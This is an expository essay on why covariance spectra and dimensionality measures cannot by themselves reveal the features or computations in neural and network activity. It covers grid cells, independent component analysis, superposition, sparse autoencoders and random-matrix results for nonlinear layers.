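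In *Dimensionality*, an essay for neuroscientists, Perich (2026) distinguishes three quantities called dimensionality. The ambient dimension is the number of recorded neurons. The embedding dimension is the number of straight axes needed to contain the activity, and the intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed along the surface on which the activity lies. A sheet of paper folded into an origami crane still has two intrinsic dimensions, but its embedding dimension is three. Eigenvalues give information about the embedding dimension, but not about whether the activity fills the space that the embedding axes span.

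Perich's main example comes from grid cells, neurons in the rat brain that each fire when the animal is at places arranged in a hexagonal pattern. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) recorded hundreds of these cells at once. For one group of 149 cells, they kept the first six principal components, which explained a particularly large share of the variance. A nonlinear method then showed that the activity within those six dimensions lay on a torus, the two-dimensional surface of a ring doughnut.

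Idealized grid cells show how activity can span six dimensions and still lie on a two-dimensional surface. Let one cell's firing rate be the sum of three waves across the floor, with equal wavelengths and directions 120 degrees apart, and let θ₁, θ₂ and θ₃ be the phases of those waves at the rat's position. Other cells differ only in where their peaks fall, so every cell's rate is a weighted sum of the same six quantities, the cosines and sines of the three phases. If the rat covers the floor evenly and the peaks are evenly spread, all six principal directions carry the same variance. But the three phases always sum to zero because the wave directions cancel, so any two phases determine the third and the surface has only two dimensions.

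If the three phases varied independently, the covariance matrix would be identical, with the same six equal eigenvalues, but the surface would have three dimensions. As with XOR, a third-order moment separates the two cases. The average of cos θ₁ cos θ₂ cos θ₃ is 1/4 for the grid and 0 for independent phases.

Gardner and colleagues confirmed the torus in real recordings using persistent cohomology, a way of counting holes. They placed a ball around every data point, steadily enlarged the balls and recorded how long each hole lasted. A torus should give one connected piece, two loops and one enclosed cavity, all long-lived. The activity of all six groups of cells fit this description while the rats foraged, and the four features outlasted everything in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

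The torus alone does not identify the mechanism either. The idealized cells above produce one whatever wiring generates their waves, because the rat moves over a floor. Gardner and colleagues asked whether connections among the grid cells themselves confine the activity to the torus, as continuous attractor models propose. Their better evidence comes from sleep, when the animal's position could not be driving the cells. The torus persisted in five of the six groups during REM sleep and in four during slow-wave sleep, which they argue rival feedforward models do not predict. More recently, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025), in *The role of oscillations in grid cells’ toroidal topology*, found that neural oscillations play a key role in the torus's appearance, so its presence may also depend on spike timing.

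Perich does not regard any of the three dimensionalities as the true one. The two-dimensional description allows accurate decoding of the rat's position, while the shape of the torus in its larger space matters for how other brain regions might read out the activity. A participation ratio of six would be a correct measurement here, but it would not show that the cells represent six separate variables.

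### The rotation that whitening leaves

An analyst who assumes that the separate variables are statistically independent and that the layer mixes them linearly can try to recover them with independent component analysis (ICA). The standard example is a room with two people talking and two microphones, where each microphone records a different weighted sum of the voices. Comon's *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?* (1994) presented ICA as an extension of principal component analysis, which can impose independence only "up to the second order".

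In matrix form, x = As, where s contains the independent sources, each scaled to variance 1, and A is the unknown mixing matrix. The covariance matrix of x is then AAᵀ. For any orthogonal matrix R, (AR)(AR)ᵀ = ARRᵀAᵀ = AAᵀ, so A and AR give the same covariance.

The two-unit layer with variances of 5, a covariance of 4 and the spectrum (9, 1) could work in at least two ways. Its units might compute 2a + b and a + 2b from independent sources a and b, or they might compute (3p + q)/√2 and (3p − q)/√2 from independent sources p and q. Both give the same covariance matrix and therefore the same principal directions. The sources p and q lie along those directions, but a and b lie along (2, 1) and (1, 2), which are not perpendicular.

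Suppose the sources are random signs, +1 or −1. The first account predicts the centred activations (3, 3), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−3, −3), which are the four non-zero activations in the original example. The second predicts (2.83, 1.41), (1.41, 2.83) and their negatives. We can therefore tell the accounts apart from the full distribution, but not from the covariance matrix.

ICA algorithms usually begin by whitening, which rescales the principal components to variance 1. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, show that the remaining mixing matrix must be orthogonal. With n sources, whitening reduces the unknowns from n² to n(n − 1)/2, which they say solves half the problem. The analyst already knows the principal directions but must still find the further rotation from them to the sources.

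Higher-order statistics can supply it. One option is kurtosis, the average fourth power minus 3 for a variable with mean 0 and variance 1. It is 0 for a Gaussian variable and −2 for a random sign. For a whitened mixture y = a cos θ + b sin θ,

kurt(y) = cos⁴θ · kurt(a) + sin⁴θ · kurt(b)

If a and b are random signs, this kurtosis is −2 when θ is 0 or 90 degrees and −1 when θ is 45 degrees. The algorithm rotates the axes until the kurtosis is as far from zero as possible, which happens when an axis lines up with a source. In the first account above, the principal components are (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, each with a kurtosis of −1, so the algorithm rotates them by 45 degrees. In the second account, the principal components are already the sources, so it doesn't rotate them.

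If both sources are Gaussian, the kurtosis is 0 at every angle, and no other statistic reveals a preferred direction, because a whitened Gaussian distribution is rotationally symmetric. The variables (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 are then also independent and Gaussian, so both accounts describe the same distribution, and even unlimited data could not distinguish them. The sources can still be identified if only one is Gaussian. If that source is b, the formula reduces to cos⁴θ · kurt(a), which singles out the direction of a, and b must lie along the perpendicular axis.

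In general, the data determine A, up to the order, scale and sign of the sources, if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. *A New Concept for Separability Problems in Blind Source Separation* credits the proof of this theorem to Comon, who relied on the Darmois–Skitovich theorem: if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent of each other, any variable that appears in both must be Gaussian. Wang and Seigal (2024) point out in *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* that the condition applies only when the sources do not outnumber the observed variables, a requirement that superposition would violate. Several covariance matrices from different times or conditions can also fix the rotation together.

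The theorem also assumes independence, which is a strong assumption for a neural network, whose features may well be correlated. Hyvärinen and Oja note that if the model does not hold, the algorithm still returns the directions along which the data look least Gaussian. For example, the three units of the XOR layer are not independent, but all their fourth-order moments match those of three independent signs, because a product of four factors cannot contain each of three units an odd number of times. An algorithm based on kurtosis would therefore treat the three units as independent components and fail to detect the XOR, which is the only computation in the layer.

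### Testing a finding against Gaussian surrogates

Second-order statistics are enough to describe some systems. The mean and covariance fully determine a Gaussian distribution. *New interpretable statistics for large-scale structure analysis and generation* (Allys, Marchand and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the cosmic microwave background, the oldest light in the universe. Its main temperature variations behave like a Gaussian field with the same statistics everywhere. The principal directions of such a field are waves, known in advance, and its power spectrum lists their variances, so the spectrum describes the field's statistics completely. The web of matter that formed later is strongly non-Gaussian, and non-Gaussian fields with the same power spectrum can look very different.

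An analyst can use surrogate data to test whether a finding about a network depends on anything beyond the covariance. Such data match chosen statistics of the real activations and are otherwise random.

1. Express the finding as a number, such as the lifetime of the longest-lived loop or the score of a clustering method.
2. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix C of the real activations, and find a matrix L with LLᵀ = C.
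3. Draw a vector z of independent Gaussian values with variance 1 and form μ + Lz. Repeat this until there are as many surrogate activations as real ones.
4. Run the original analysis on the surrogates, with every setting unchanged.
5. Repeat the last two steps many times and see where the real value falls among the surrogate values.

A Gaussian is a principled choice for the surrogates because it has the largest entropy of all distributions with a given mean and covariance, and so adds the least further structure. If the surrogates routinely reproduce the finding, second-order structure is enough to account for it.

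On 1,000 activations from the XOR layer, the third-order moment is 1. Across surrogates it would average 0 with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so the real value would stand out. The participation ratio would not, because the surrogates have the same covariance up to sampling error. For the same reason, no result based on the activation spectrum alone can show that a layer contains more than second-order structure.

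The surrogates must also match whatever second-order structure the analysis can detect. Successive activations in a recording or a text are often correlated, so a smooth path through activation space would stand out against independent draws even if it reflected nothing more than those correlations. A fair comparison would match the covariances across time, and also across experimental conditions if the analysis compares them. In the grid-cell study, Gardner and colleagues shifted each cell's spike times at random, which breaks the relations between cells, including pairwise correlations. The torus stood out against these shuffles, which shows that it depends on relations between cells, but not that it needs more than pairwise ones. A Gaussian surrogate would test that directly, and the torus should still stand out, because a Gaussian cloud is densest at its centre and has no lasting cavity.

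If the surrogates reproduce a finding, it may still be true and useful. The analysis has given no evidence of higher-order structure in the layer, but such structure may still exist, and with few activations, sampling error may hide a real difference between the layer and the surrogates. The test also does not favour any one of the mechanisms that share the covariance.

A statistic that falls outside the range for Gaussian surrogates is easier to overinterpret than one that falls inside it. Three independent coin flips compute nothing, yet their excess kurtosis of −2 would lie far outside that range because the units take only two values. Activations after a ReLU would also differ from the surrogates, since they are never negative and Gaussian samples often are. Surrogates that match more properties of the data make the comparison more informative. Allys and colleagues generated artificial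 maps of cosmic matter that matched a set of statistics linking different scales, and the maps also reproduced several standard measures of the real structure. For the XOR layer, a better surrogate would take only the values +1 and −1 and match the layer's means and covariances. The maximum-entropy distribution under those conditions is three independent coin flips, which differ from the XOR layer only in the relation among all three units.

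## Superposition: different sets of features behind one spectrum

The recovery theorem for independent component analysis applies only when a layer has at least as many units as sources. Under superposition, the layer has fewer units than features. The covariance then does not determine the number of features or their directions.

### The covariance of superposed features

Suppose that a layer of m units represents N features, with N larger than m. Let f be the column of feature values for one input, and let the columns of an m × N matrix W be the features' directions. The activation is h = Wf, the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the value of its feature. If f is centred and has covariance matrix C_f, the covariance matrix of the activations is

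C = E[hhᵀ] = W E[ffᵀ] Wᵀ = W C_f Wᵀ

For uncorrelated features that all have variance v, this simplifies to C = vWWᵀ. Multiplying W on the right by any orthogonal N × N matrix can change the features' directions but leaves C unchanged, as with the mixing matrix in independent component analysis.

The spectrum doesn't determine the number of features either. Any m × m covariance matrix C can be written as LLᵀ for some square matrix L. Let P be the first m rows of any N × N orthogonal matrix, with N ≥ m. Since PPᵀ = I, setting W = LP gives WWᵀ = LPPᵀLᵀ = C. Any covariance matrix of m units can therefore come from m uncorrelated features of variance 1, or from any larger number of them. For example, the spectrum (9, 1) fits both two features with directions (3, 0) and (0, 1) and three features with directions (2.45, 0), (−1.22, 0.71) and (−1.22, −0.71).

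### Two, three or five features in a plane

A fairer comparison uses feature directions of equal length, such as the three unit vectors (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2), which are 120 degrees apart. The squares of the first coordinates add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/4 = 3/2, those of the second add up to 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2, and the products of the two coordinates add up to 0. So if these vectors are the columns of W, WWᵀ is 3/2 times the identity. If the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 2/3, the covariance matrix is the identity, as it is for two uncorrelated features of variance 1 with perpendicular unit directions.

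For any N of at least three, N evenly spaced unit vectors make WWᵀ equal to N/2 times the identity, so a variance of 2/N for each feature gives the same flat spectrum.

| Directions | Features | Variance of each | Eigenvalues | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular pair | 2 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2/3 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2/5 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| 100 evenly spaced | 100 | 1/50 | 1, 1 | 2 |

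The participation ratio is also 2 in every row. Both measures count directions of variance, and a plane has only two perpendicular directions, no matter how many features lie in it.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues trained small networks to compress features into fewer hidden units and then reconstruct them through a ReLU. One network had five features of decreasing importance and two hidden units. When the features were nearly always active, the network represented the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero on 80 per cent of inputs, it represented four features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it represented all five, in a pentagon. With ideal unit-length directions and equal variances, the activation spectrum would be flat in all three cases, even though the number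 of represented features differs.

Larger versions of the network also produced triangles and tetrahedra. Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that such neat geometry was at least partly specific to their toy model. The covariance is ambiguous either way, because the proof with L and P applies to any set of directions.

### Rare features and common ones

In the toy networks, the number of features that fitted into two units depended on how often each feature was active. A feature's variance does not determine how often it is active. A feature that is 10 or −10 with equal probability on 1% of inputs, and 0 otherwise, has mean 0 and variance 0.01 × 100 = 1. A feature that is 2 or −2 with equal probability on 25% of inputs, and 0 otherwise, also has mean 0 and variance 0.25 × 4 = 1. If these two features have perpendicular directions, exchanging them leaves every second-order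 statistic of the layer unchanged.

The average fourth power, however, is 0.01 × 10,000 = 100 for the rare feature and 0.25 × 16 = 4 for the common one. Sparsity, meaning that a feature is zero on most inputs, therefore affects the shape of a distribution in a way that variance does not measure. Features that are never negative would also differ in their means, but the layer's bias can shift the mean by any amount, and the covariance calculation subtracts it.

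Sparse autoencoders exploit this extra information. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a layer's activation as a combination of directions from a large dictionary, with most of the coefficients at zero. In the basic version that Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ|zⱼ|

where ĥ is the reconstruction, the zⱼ are the coefficients and α sets the weight of the penalty on them.

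The penalty can distinguish between rotated dictionaries. Suppose a layer has two features with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and only the first is active, with value 1. A dictionary of the true directions rebuilds the activation (1, 0) with a single coefficient of 1. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees needs two coefficients of 0.71, which add up to 1.41. The squared error is zero in both cases, so only the penalty favours the true directions. If the two features always occurred together with equal values, the activation would be a multiple of (1, 1) and the penalty would favour the rotated dictionary instead. The method therefore relies on the features being sparse and not always occurring together. Even then, the result depends on the training run. Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that autoencoders with 131,000 features,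 trained on one layer of the language model Llama 3 8B from different random starting weights, shared only 30 per cent of their features.

### An easy feature and a hard one

A feature's variance depends on how the network learns and computes it, as well as on how rare the feature is and how strongly it appears. The evidence comes from controlled experiments in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024). *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), an essay addressed mainly to neuroscientists, discusses what this implies for reading computations from activations.

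One of their networks received 32 binary inputs and produced two outputs. The easy output copied one input. The hard output indicated whether an odd number of four other inputs were 1, which extends XOR from two inputs to four. The remaining 27 inputs were noise. After training, the network computed both outputs perfectly on new data. They then used linear regression to predict the last hidden layer's activations from each feature separately. The easy feature explained over 50 per cent of the variance, and the hard feature about 5 per cent.

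A plot of the first two principal components showed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature. The hard feature had no visible influence on the plot, and it would barely affect the participation ratio either. If one direction carries half the variance, the squares of the eigenvalues' shares sum to at least 0.25, so the participation ratio cannot exceed 4, however wide the layer is. A principal direction with 5 per cent of the variance adds only 0.0025 to that sum.

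The network used the hard feature's representation, even though it accounted for only a small share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues took the difference between the activity predicted with a feature present and with it absent, and added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This could flip the network's answer for either feature without changing its answer for the other, unless the change was extremely large. Flipping the hard answer took smaller changes than flipping the easy one.

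The imbalance has two known causes. Networks learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to end up with more variance. Training on the hard feature before introducing the easy one narrowed the gap, but the easy feature still dominated.

The other cause is that a nonlinear feature has several natural representations that are not equivalent. For XOR of two inputs X and Y, one hidden unit might compute "X or Y" and another "X and Y", or one might compute "X but not Y" and the other "Y but not X". The first pair gives the same activations when only X is 1 as when only Y is 1. The second pair distinguishes those cases but gives the same activations when both inputs are 0 as when both are 1. Each pair loses information that the other keeps, so no transformation can turn one pair's activations into the other's.

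With balanced inputs, the XOR value explains only a third of the variance of either pair of units, even though computing XOR is all they do. The rest comes from differences between inputs with the same answer. A regression on the answer alone therefore understates the activity involved in a nonlinear computation. Lampinen and colleagues corrected for this by predicting the activations from every possible pattern of the four relevant inputs. The correction alone did not close the gap, but in networks that had learned the hard feature first, it removed the gap and sometimes slightly reversed it.

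Features present in 10 per cent of the training data also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50 per cent, although the networks computed both perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues suggest this is because common features receive more updates during training and so are learned earlier. But part of the difference would arise even if the network treated both features identically. If a feature is present in a fraction p of inputs and moves the activation by a fixed amount when present, it contributes variance proportional to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for the common features and 0.09 for the rare ones.

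An analyst cannot simply correct for these tendencies, because some networks reverse them. Networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly silences units during training, ended up slightly favouring the hard feature. In one image task, colour, the easiest property to learn, accounted for the most variance in plain convolutional networks, but shape, the hardest, accounted for the most in residual networks, whose layers add to earlier activations rather than replacing them.

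### Computing on encrypted values

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption to show how much the form of an activation can differ from the computation it serves. Ordinary encrypted data must be decrypted before a computer can calculate with it, but homomorphic encryption allows arbitrary calculations on the encrypted values themselves. Each step produces a new encrypted value, which decrypts to the result that the original calculation would have reached at that step. The computation is systematic throughout, but its intermediate values are in a format designed to be unreadable.

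Such a scheme is secure only if no efficient test can tell encryptions of different messages apart without the key. Calculating a covariance spectrum is an efficient test, so the intermediate values of one encrypted program should have practically the same spectrum whichever messages of a given length it processes.

This shows only what is possible, and trained networks may be nothing like it. Lampinen and colleagues note that homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses. They suggest that similar practical constraints may lead brains and trained networks to use simpler formats, which would help explain why different systems often develop similar activity.

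They also acknowledge that the easy feature has a causal role, and that two networks that both compute it look similar because they share part of their computation. They accept that "bias" is a debatable word for the imbalance, which reflects real differences between the features and affects how large a disturbance the network can withstand. But they doubt that analysing activations can give a complete account of a system when nobody knows beforehand which features to look for. Ignoring variance would not solve the problem, because much of a layer's activity has no effect on behaviour. In the network with two outputs, all but two directions of the final hidden layer must be irrelevant to what it does. They recommend describing the behaviour as fully as possible and then looking for the activity that causes each part of it.

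### When the covariance constrains the features

The examples of flat spectra assumed uncorrelated features. Correlations can change the spectrum because the feature covariance C_f is part of W C_f Wᵀ. If the second and third features of the triangle have a correlation of 0.5 and the first is uncorrelated with both, the eigenvalues change from (1, 1) to (1.17, 0.5). But two perpendicular, uncorrelated features with variances of 1.17 and 0.5 would give the same spectrum. If all three pairs have a correlation of 0.5, the spectrum is still flat, at (0.5, 0.5).

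Correlations can also influence which directions a network learns. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this using data with known features. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words occurred in a passage of text, and a network had to compress and reconstruct that record. In the text, January occurs with December and February more often than with August. The first two principal components of the data for the twelve month words place the months in a circle, as do those of the directions the network learned for them. Overlap between the directions of correlated words can help the network reconstruct the input. For example, the presence of "December" helped it reconstruct "Christmas".

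In such a case the covariance of the data does predict something about how features are arranged. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) report consistent results in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*. For each kind of input correlation, they trained ten networks to represent 30 classes in ten dimensions, then compared the angles between class directions across networks. The average correlation between two networks' angles was 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated and 0.88 when they had global correlations. If the inputs are strongly correlated, we can therefore expect different training runs to reach similar arrangements, up to a rotation.

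The reverse inference, from an arrangement to the correlations behind it, is much weaker. Prieto and colleagues trained networks on twelve artificial features with a circular pattern of correlations. The learned directions formed a circle in networks with fewer than six hidden units, but formed opposite pairs in networks with six to ten. Circles can also appear without any correlation between inputs. Networks that add numbers on a clock face, where 11 plus 2 is 1, learn circles because they calculate with the sine and cosine of an angle. Prieto and colleagues propose checking whether an arrangement matches how often the features occur together, but this requires already knowing the features.

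A layer can even lose individual features when they are strongly correlated. When Elhage and colleagues gave a network two correlated features, a and b, but room for only one, it represented their principal component, (a + b)/√2, and discarded the difference, so no analysis of that layer could recover a and b separately.

Features can sometimes be counted if a model of their sparsity is known. Suppose that every feature has a direction of length 1, is active on 10 per cent of inputs independently of the others, and takes a value uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 when active. Each feature's variance is then 0.1/3 − 0.05² ≈ 0.031. With N features, the layer's total variance, which is the sum of its eigenvalues, is N times that, or about 0.06 for two features and 0.15 for five. The total identifies N only because the variance and length are known in advance. If the lengths could vary, two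 features with longer directions could produce the same total as five with shorter ones.

The individual eigenvalues can give more detail under stronger assumptions. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) analyses the eigenvalues of WWᵀ, which come from the weights rather than the activations. In its example, rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a third axis. For unit-length directions in such an arrangement, each eigenvalue is the number of features in a subspace divided by its dimension. The plane therefore gives two eigenvalues of 3/2 and the axis gives one of 2, so an analyst can read both groups from the eigenvalues.

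This works if the features use all of the layer's capacity. For a feature with a unit-length direction, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as 1 divided by the sum of its squared dot products with all the features' directions, including its own. That is 2/3 for each point of the triangle and 1/2 each for heads and tails, for a total of 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, the number of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues prove that when the total reaches the number of dimensions, every feature lies within a single eigenspace of WWᵀ, a subspace whose directions all share one eigenvalue. The total was close to that limit across 3,200 training runs, but they tested only toy models.

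Even at full capacity, the eigenvalues determine the geometry only for simplices, the shapes formed by d + 1 evenly spread directions in d dimensions, such as the triangle and the opposite pair. If four unit vectors in a plane form two perpendicular pairs, WWᵀ is twice the identity whatever the angle between the pairs. Applying the method to an activation spectrum also requires knowing that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. For example, three perpendicular features with variances of 3/2, 3/2 and 2 would give the same activation spectrum as the five features rock, paper, scissors, heads and tails.

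Sparsity may not be enough to identify features when many of them share a small subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues generated 32-dimensional activations by adding up eight features at a time from a known set of 100, of which 80 had generic directions and 20 lay in one plane. They then trained several sparse autoencoders on these activations. Every run recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly. A feature learned for the crowded plane had about a one in four chance of reappearing in another run, although the runs found overlapping subspaces.

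## Nonlinear layers and algorithms that share a spectrum

Most layers apply a nonlinear function to each unit's weighted sum of inputs. Without such functions, a stack of layers could compute only what a single linear layer can, so it could not compute even exclusive-or. The form of the nonlinearity is therefore part of the mechanism. But for one wide layer with random weights and random inputs, the spectrum depends on that form only through two numbers.

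### Two numbers from a whole function

Suppose that a layer has d units and receives N inputs, each a vector of n numbers. Let W be the d × n matrix of weights and let D be the n × N matrix with one input in each column. If every unit applies the function f, the activations are

Y = f(WD/√n)

where f acts on each entry separately. The entries of W and D are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Each entry of WD/√n adds up many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately a standard Gaussian variable z. We also need f to be centred, which means that f(z) averages zero.

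As n, d and N grow in fixed proportions, the distribution of the eigenvalues of YYᵀ/N approaches a limit. Apart from the proportions, the limit depends only on

θ₁ = E[f(z)²]  and  θ₂ = (E[f′(z)])²

The constant θ₁ is the variance of a unit's output. Integrating by parts gives E[f′(z)] = E[z f(z)], which is the slope of the straight line that best fits f. So θ₂ is the variance that the line accounts for, and θ₁ − θ₂ is the variance of the nonlinear remainder. The two constants are equal only if f is linear.

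Pennington and Worah derived this result in 2017 for Gaussian weights and data. Benigni and Péché (2019), in *Eigenvalue distribution of some nonlinear models of random matrices*, extended it to other distributions without heavy tails. Piccolo and Schröder (2021), in *Analysis of one-hidden-layer Neural Networks via the Resolvent Method*, derived the same equation for the limit with a different proof. They assume that f is infinitely differentiable and that the weights and data have finite moments of every order. Their proof applies to the sigmoid function, once centred, but not to ReLU, which has a corner at zero.

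### A quadratic, a cosine and a cubic

The functions (z² − 1)/√2 and (cos z − 0.607)/0.447 have the same two constants, θ₁ = 1 and θ₂ = 0. Subtracting the averages, which are 1 for z² and e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 for cos z, centres the functions. Dividing by the standard deviations, √2 and about 0.447, then makes θ₁ equal to 1. θ₂ is 0 because the derivatives are proportional to z and −sin z, which average zero as positive and negative values of z cancel.

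Both functions are infinitely differentiable, as Piccolo and Schröder's proof requires. Benigni and Péché limit how fast f and its derivatives may grow. The cosine satisfies their condition, and although the quadratic grows too fast, they prove a separate theorem for polynomials.

The cosine and the quadratic are more similar than they look. A cosine is close to an upside-down parabola near zero, and the two functions have a correlation of −0.96 over the Gaussian distribution. The cubic (z³ − 3z)/√6 is a stronger example because it also has the constants 1 and 0 but is uncorrelated with the quadratic.

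| Function | θ₁ | θ₂ | Average fourth power of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| (z² − 1)/√2 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| (cos z − 0.607)/0.447 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 |
| (z³ − 3z)/√6 | 1 | 0 | 93 |

When θ₂ is 0, the limit is the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of a table of independent random numbers. For variance 1 and a ratio c = d/N below 1, the eigenvalues lie between (1 − √c)² and (1 + √c)². With 1,000 units and 4,000 inputs, that range is 0.25 to 2.25, and the participation ratio is about d/(1 + c) = 800. Layers of quadratic units, cosine units and pure noise would all give these figures, although a histogram of a single unit's outputs would easily tell them apart.

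The theorem describes the overall distribution of the eigenvalues, so a few at the edge could still depend on f. Benigni and Péché settle the behaviour of the largest eigenvalue only for odd functions, such as the cubic.

The spectrum can also fail to show how deep a layer is. Benigni and Péché prove that if f is bounded, θ₂ is 0, and the signals are rescaled between layers, the spectrum of every layer of a deep random network follows the Marchenko–Pastur law. The law's only parameter is the number of units in the layer divided by the number of inputs. This result covers the cosine but not the quadratic or the cubic, which are unbounded. It also requires that the units have no biases. Piccolo and Schröder found that when a random bias is added to each unit, no choice of f preserves the distribution from layer to layer.

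### A nonlinear layer that resembles a noisy linear one

The two constants have a simple origin in the covariance between units. We can write f as a sum of a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on, with the polynomials chosen to be uncorrelated with one another under the Gaussian distribution. If a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on are the sizes of these parts, and ρ is the cosine of the angle between two units' weight vectors, the covariance of their outputs is approximately

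a₁²ρ + a₂²ρ² + a₃²ρ³ + …

Random vectors in n dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with ρ typically around 1/√n. If n is 10,000, ρ is about 0.01 and ρ² about 0.0001, so only the linear term matters much between different units. For a unit paired with itself, ρ is 1 and every term contributes. Since a₁² = θ₂ and the squared sizes of all the terms add up to θ₁, the covariance matrix is nearly that of a linear layer whose units each receive independent noise of variance θ₁ − θ₂.

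This is the idea behind Gaussian equivalence. Demir and Doğan (2024), in *Input-Label Correlation Governs a Linear-to-Nonlinear Transition in Random Features under Spiked Covariance*, write the substitute for the activations as

μ₀ + μ₁(linear part) + μ*(independent Gaussian noise)

where μ₀ is the function's mean, μ₁² = θ₂ and μ*² = θ₁ − θ₂. For ReLU, μ₀ is 0.40, μ₁ is 0.5 and μ* is 0.30, so the straight line accounts for about 73 per cent of the output's variance. Earlier work had shown that for inputs with no preferred direction, the substitution also preserves the training and test errors of a linear readout trained on the layer.

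The nonlinear part is still a fixed function of the input. If we present the same input twice, a noiseless nonlinear layer gives the same activations both times, while a noisy linear layer does not. A spectrum computed from distinct inputs doesn't include this comparison because each input appears only once.

### Where the equivalence fails

Whether Gaussian equivalence holds depends on the inputs, the task and the weights. Demir and Doğan studied inputs with extra variance along one direction. When the label depended mainly on a direction nearly perpendicular to that one, the noisy linear model still predicted the test error. When the two directions were closely aligned and the extra variance was large, higher-order parts of f affected the error, and predicting it required a noisy polynomial model. Experiments with photographs showed a similar transition.

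Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025, *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it*) found that the Gaussian substitute can fail even for Gaussian inputs with no preferred direction. They let the numbers of units and training examples grow with the square of the input dimension. With a label that depends on a single direction, the substitute predicted the error correctly when training and testing both used squared error, but not when either used another measure, such as the share of examples misclassified. The readout's output contained the square of a Gaussian variable, so the substitute matched its mean and covariance but not the shape of its distribution. Squared error depends only on the mean and covariance, so the mismatch does not affect it. Wen and colleagues corrected the predictions by adding a small number of non-Gaussian components to the substitute.

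Training undermines the argument more fundamentally, because it can align the weight vectors of different units. Two units with an overlap of 0.8 have a covariance of 0.8² = 0.64 if they are quadratic and 0.8³ ≈ 0.51 if they are cubic. The two layers then have spectra of (1.64, 0.36) and (1.51, 0.49), so the function does affect the eigenvalues. But cubic units with an overlap of 0.862 also have a covariance of 0.64, and therefore the same spectrum as the quadratic pair, so an analyst who doesn't know the weights can't work out the function from the spectrum.

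Benigni and Péché call their multilayer model a toy because training creates dependencies among the weights that random matrix theory cannot yet handle. Still, Wen and colleagues cite several numerical studies in which Gaussian substitutes accurately predicted errors for trained networks and real data. Matching covariances therefore seem to be enough in some cases to predict a readout's error, but the theorem does not guarantee this in general for trained layers.

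### Exponents that come from the data

The two-constant theorem assumes inputs without any structure, whereas the eigenvalues of natural images fall off roughly as a power law. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model*, proved that a random layer largely inherits this decay. Their inputs are Gaussian with an exponent α greater than 1. The weights are Gaussian too, and f is a polynomial of degree p. If the inputs have enough dimensions, the layer's eigenvalue of rank j is then, for almost all ranks, of order

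(log^(p−1)(j + 1) / j)^α

The exponent α is the same before and after the layer. The function f contributes a logarithmic factor that depends on its degree, and constants that do not affect the rate of decay.

At realistic sizes, the logarithm distorts the fitted exponent. For inputs with α = 1.31, the spectra that Paquette and colleagues calculated for squares and cubes gave fitted exponents between 1.06 and 1.17, a reduction of 0.14 to 0.25. A random layer with ReLU or tanh lowered the fitted exponent by up to 0.26. Because these reductions overlap, an analyst could not use them to tell which function the layer applies.

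They also passed CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, through several image classifiers. The spectrum at every layer was close to a power law, both before and after training. The images themselves had a fitted exponent of 1.35. In a residual network with random weights, the layers' exponents ranged from 1.13 to 1.34. After training, the last layer's exponent was 1.40 in the residual network, 1.46 in a plain convolutional network and 1.53 in a fully connected one.

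A power law in a hidden layer is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned anything, since untrained layers have one too. Power laws in visual cortex raise the same question of whether they reflect learning. A useful comparison would measure the exponent over the same range of ranks for the inputs and for the same architecture with random weights. The trained networks here differed from both baselines, but only by amounts similar to the logarithmic distortion from a single layer.

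### What happens after the nonlinearity in language models

In *NerVE*, Jha and Reagen measured spectra before and after the nonlinear function in each feed-forward block of GPT-2 and LLaMA-style language models. They trained these models, which had 71 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on code or web text. In the standard GPT-2 models, the participation ratio and spectral entropy were higher after the nonlinearity than before it throughout training, and the largest eigenvalues took a smaller share of the variance. This held for both ReLU and GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. The main findings also extended to an image classifier that was not a transformer.

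They then compared these measures with loss. Within each training run, the participation ratio before the nonlinearity had a correlation of −0.97 or stronger with validation loss. After the nonlinearity, the correlation ranged from −0.85 to −0.95. They also compared the measures with perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, across finished models of eight different widths. Most of these correlations were strong. One exception was the correlation between perplexity and spectral entropy before the nonlinearity in ReLU models without normalisation layers, which was 0.03.

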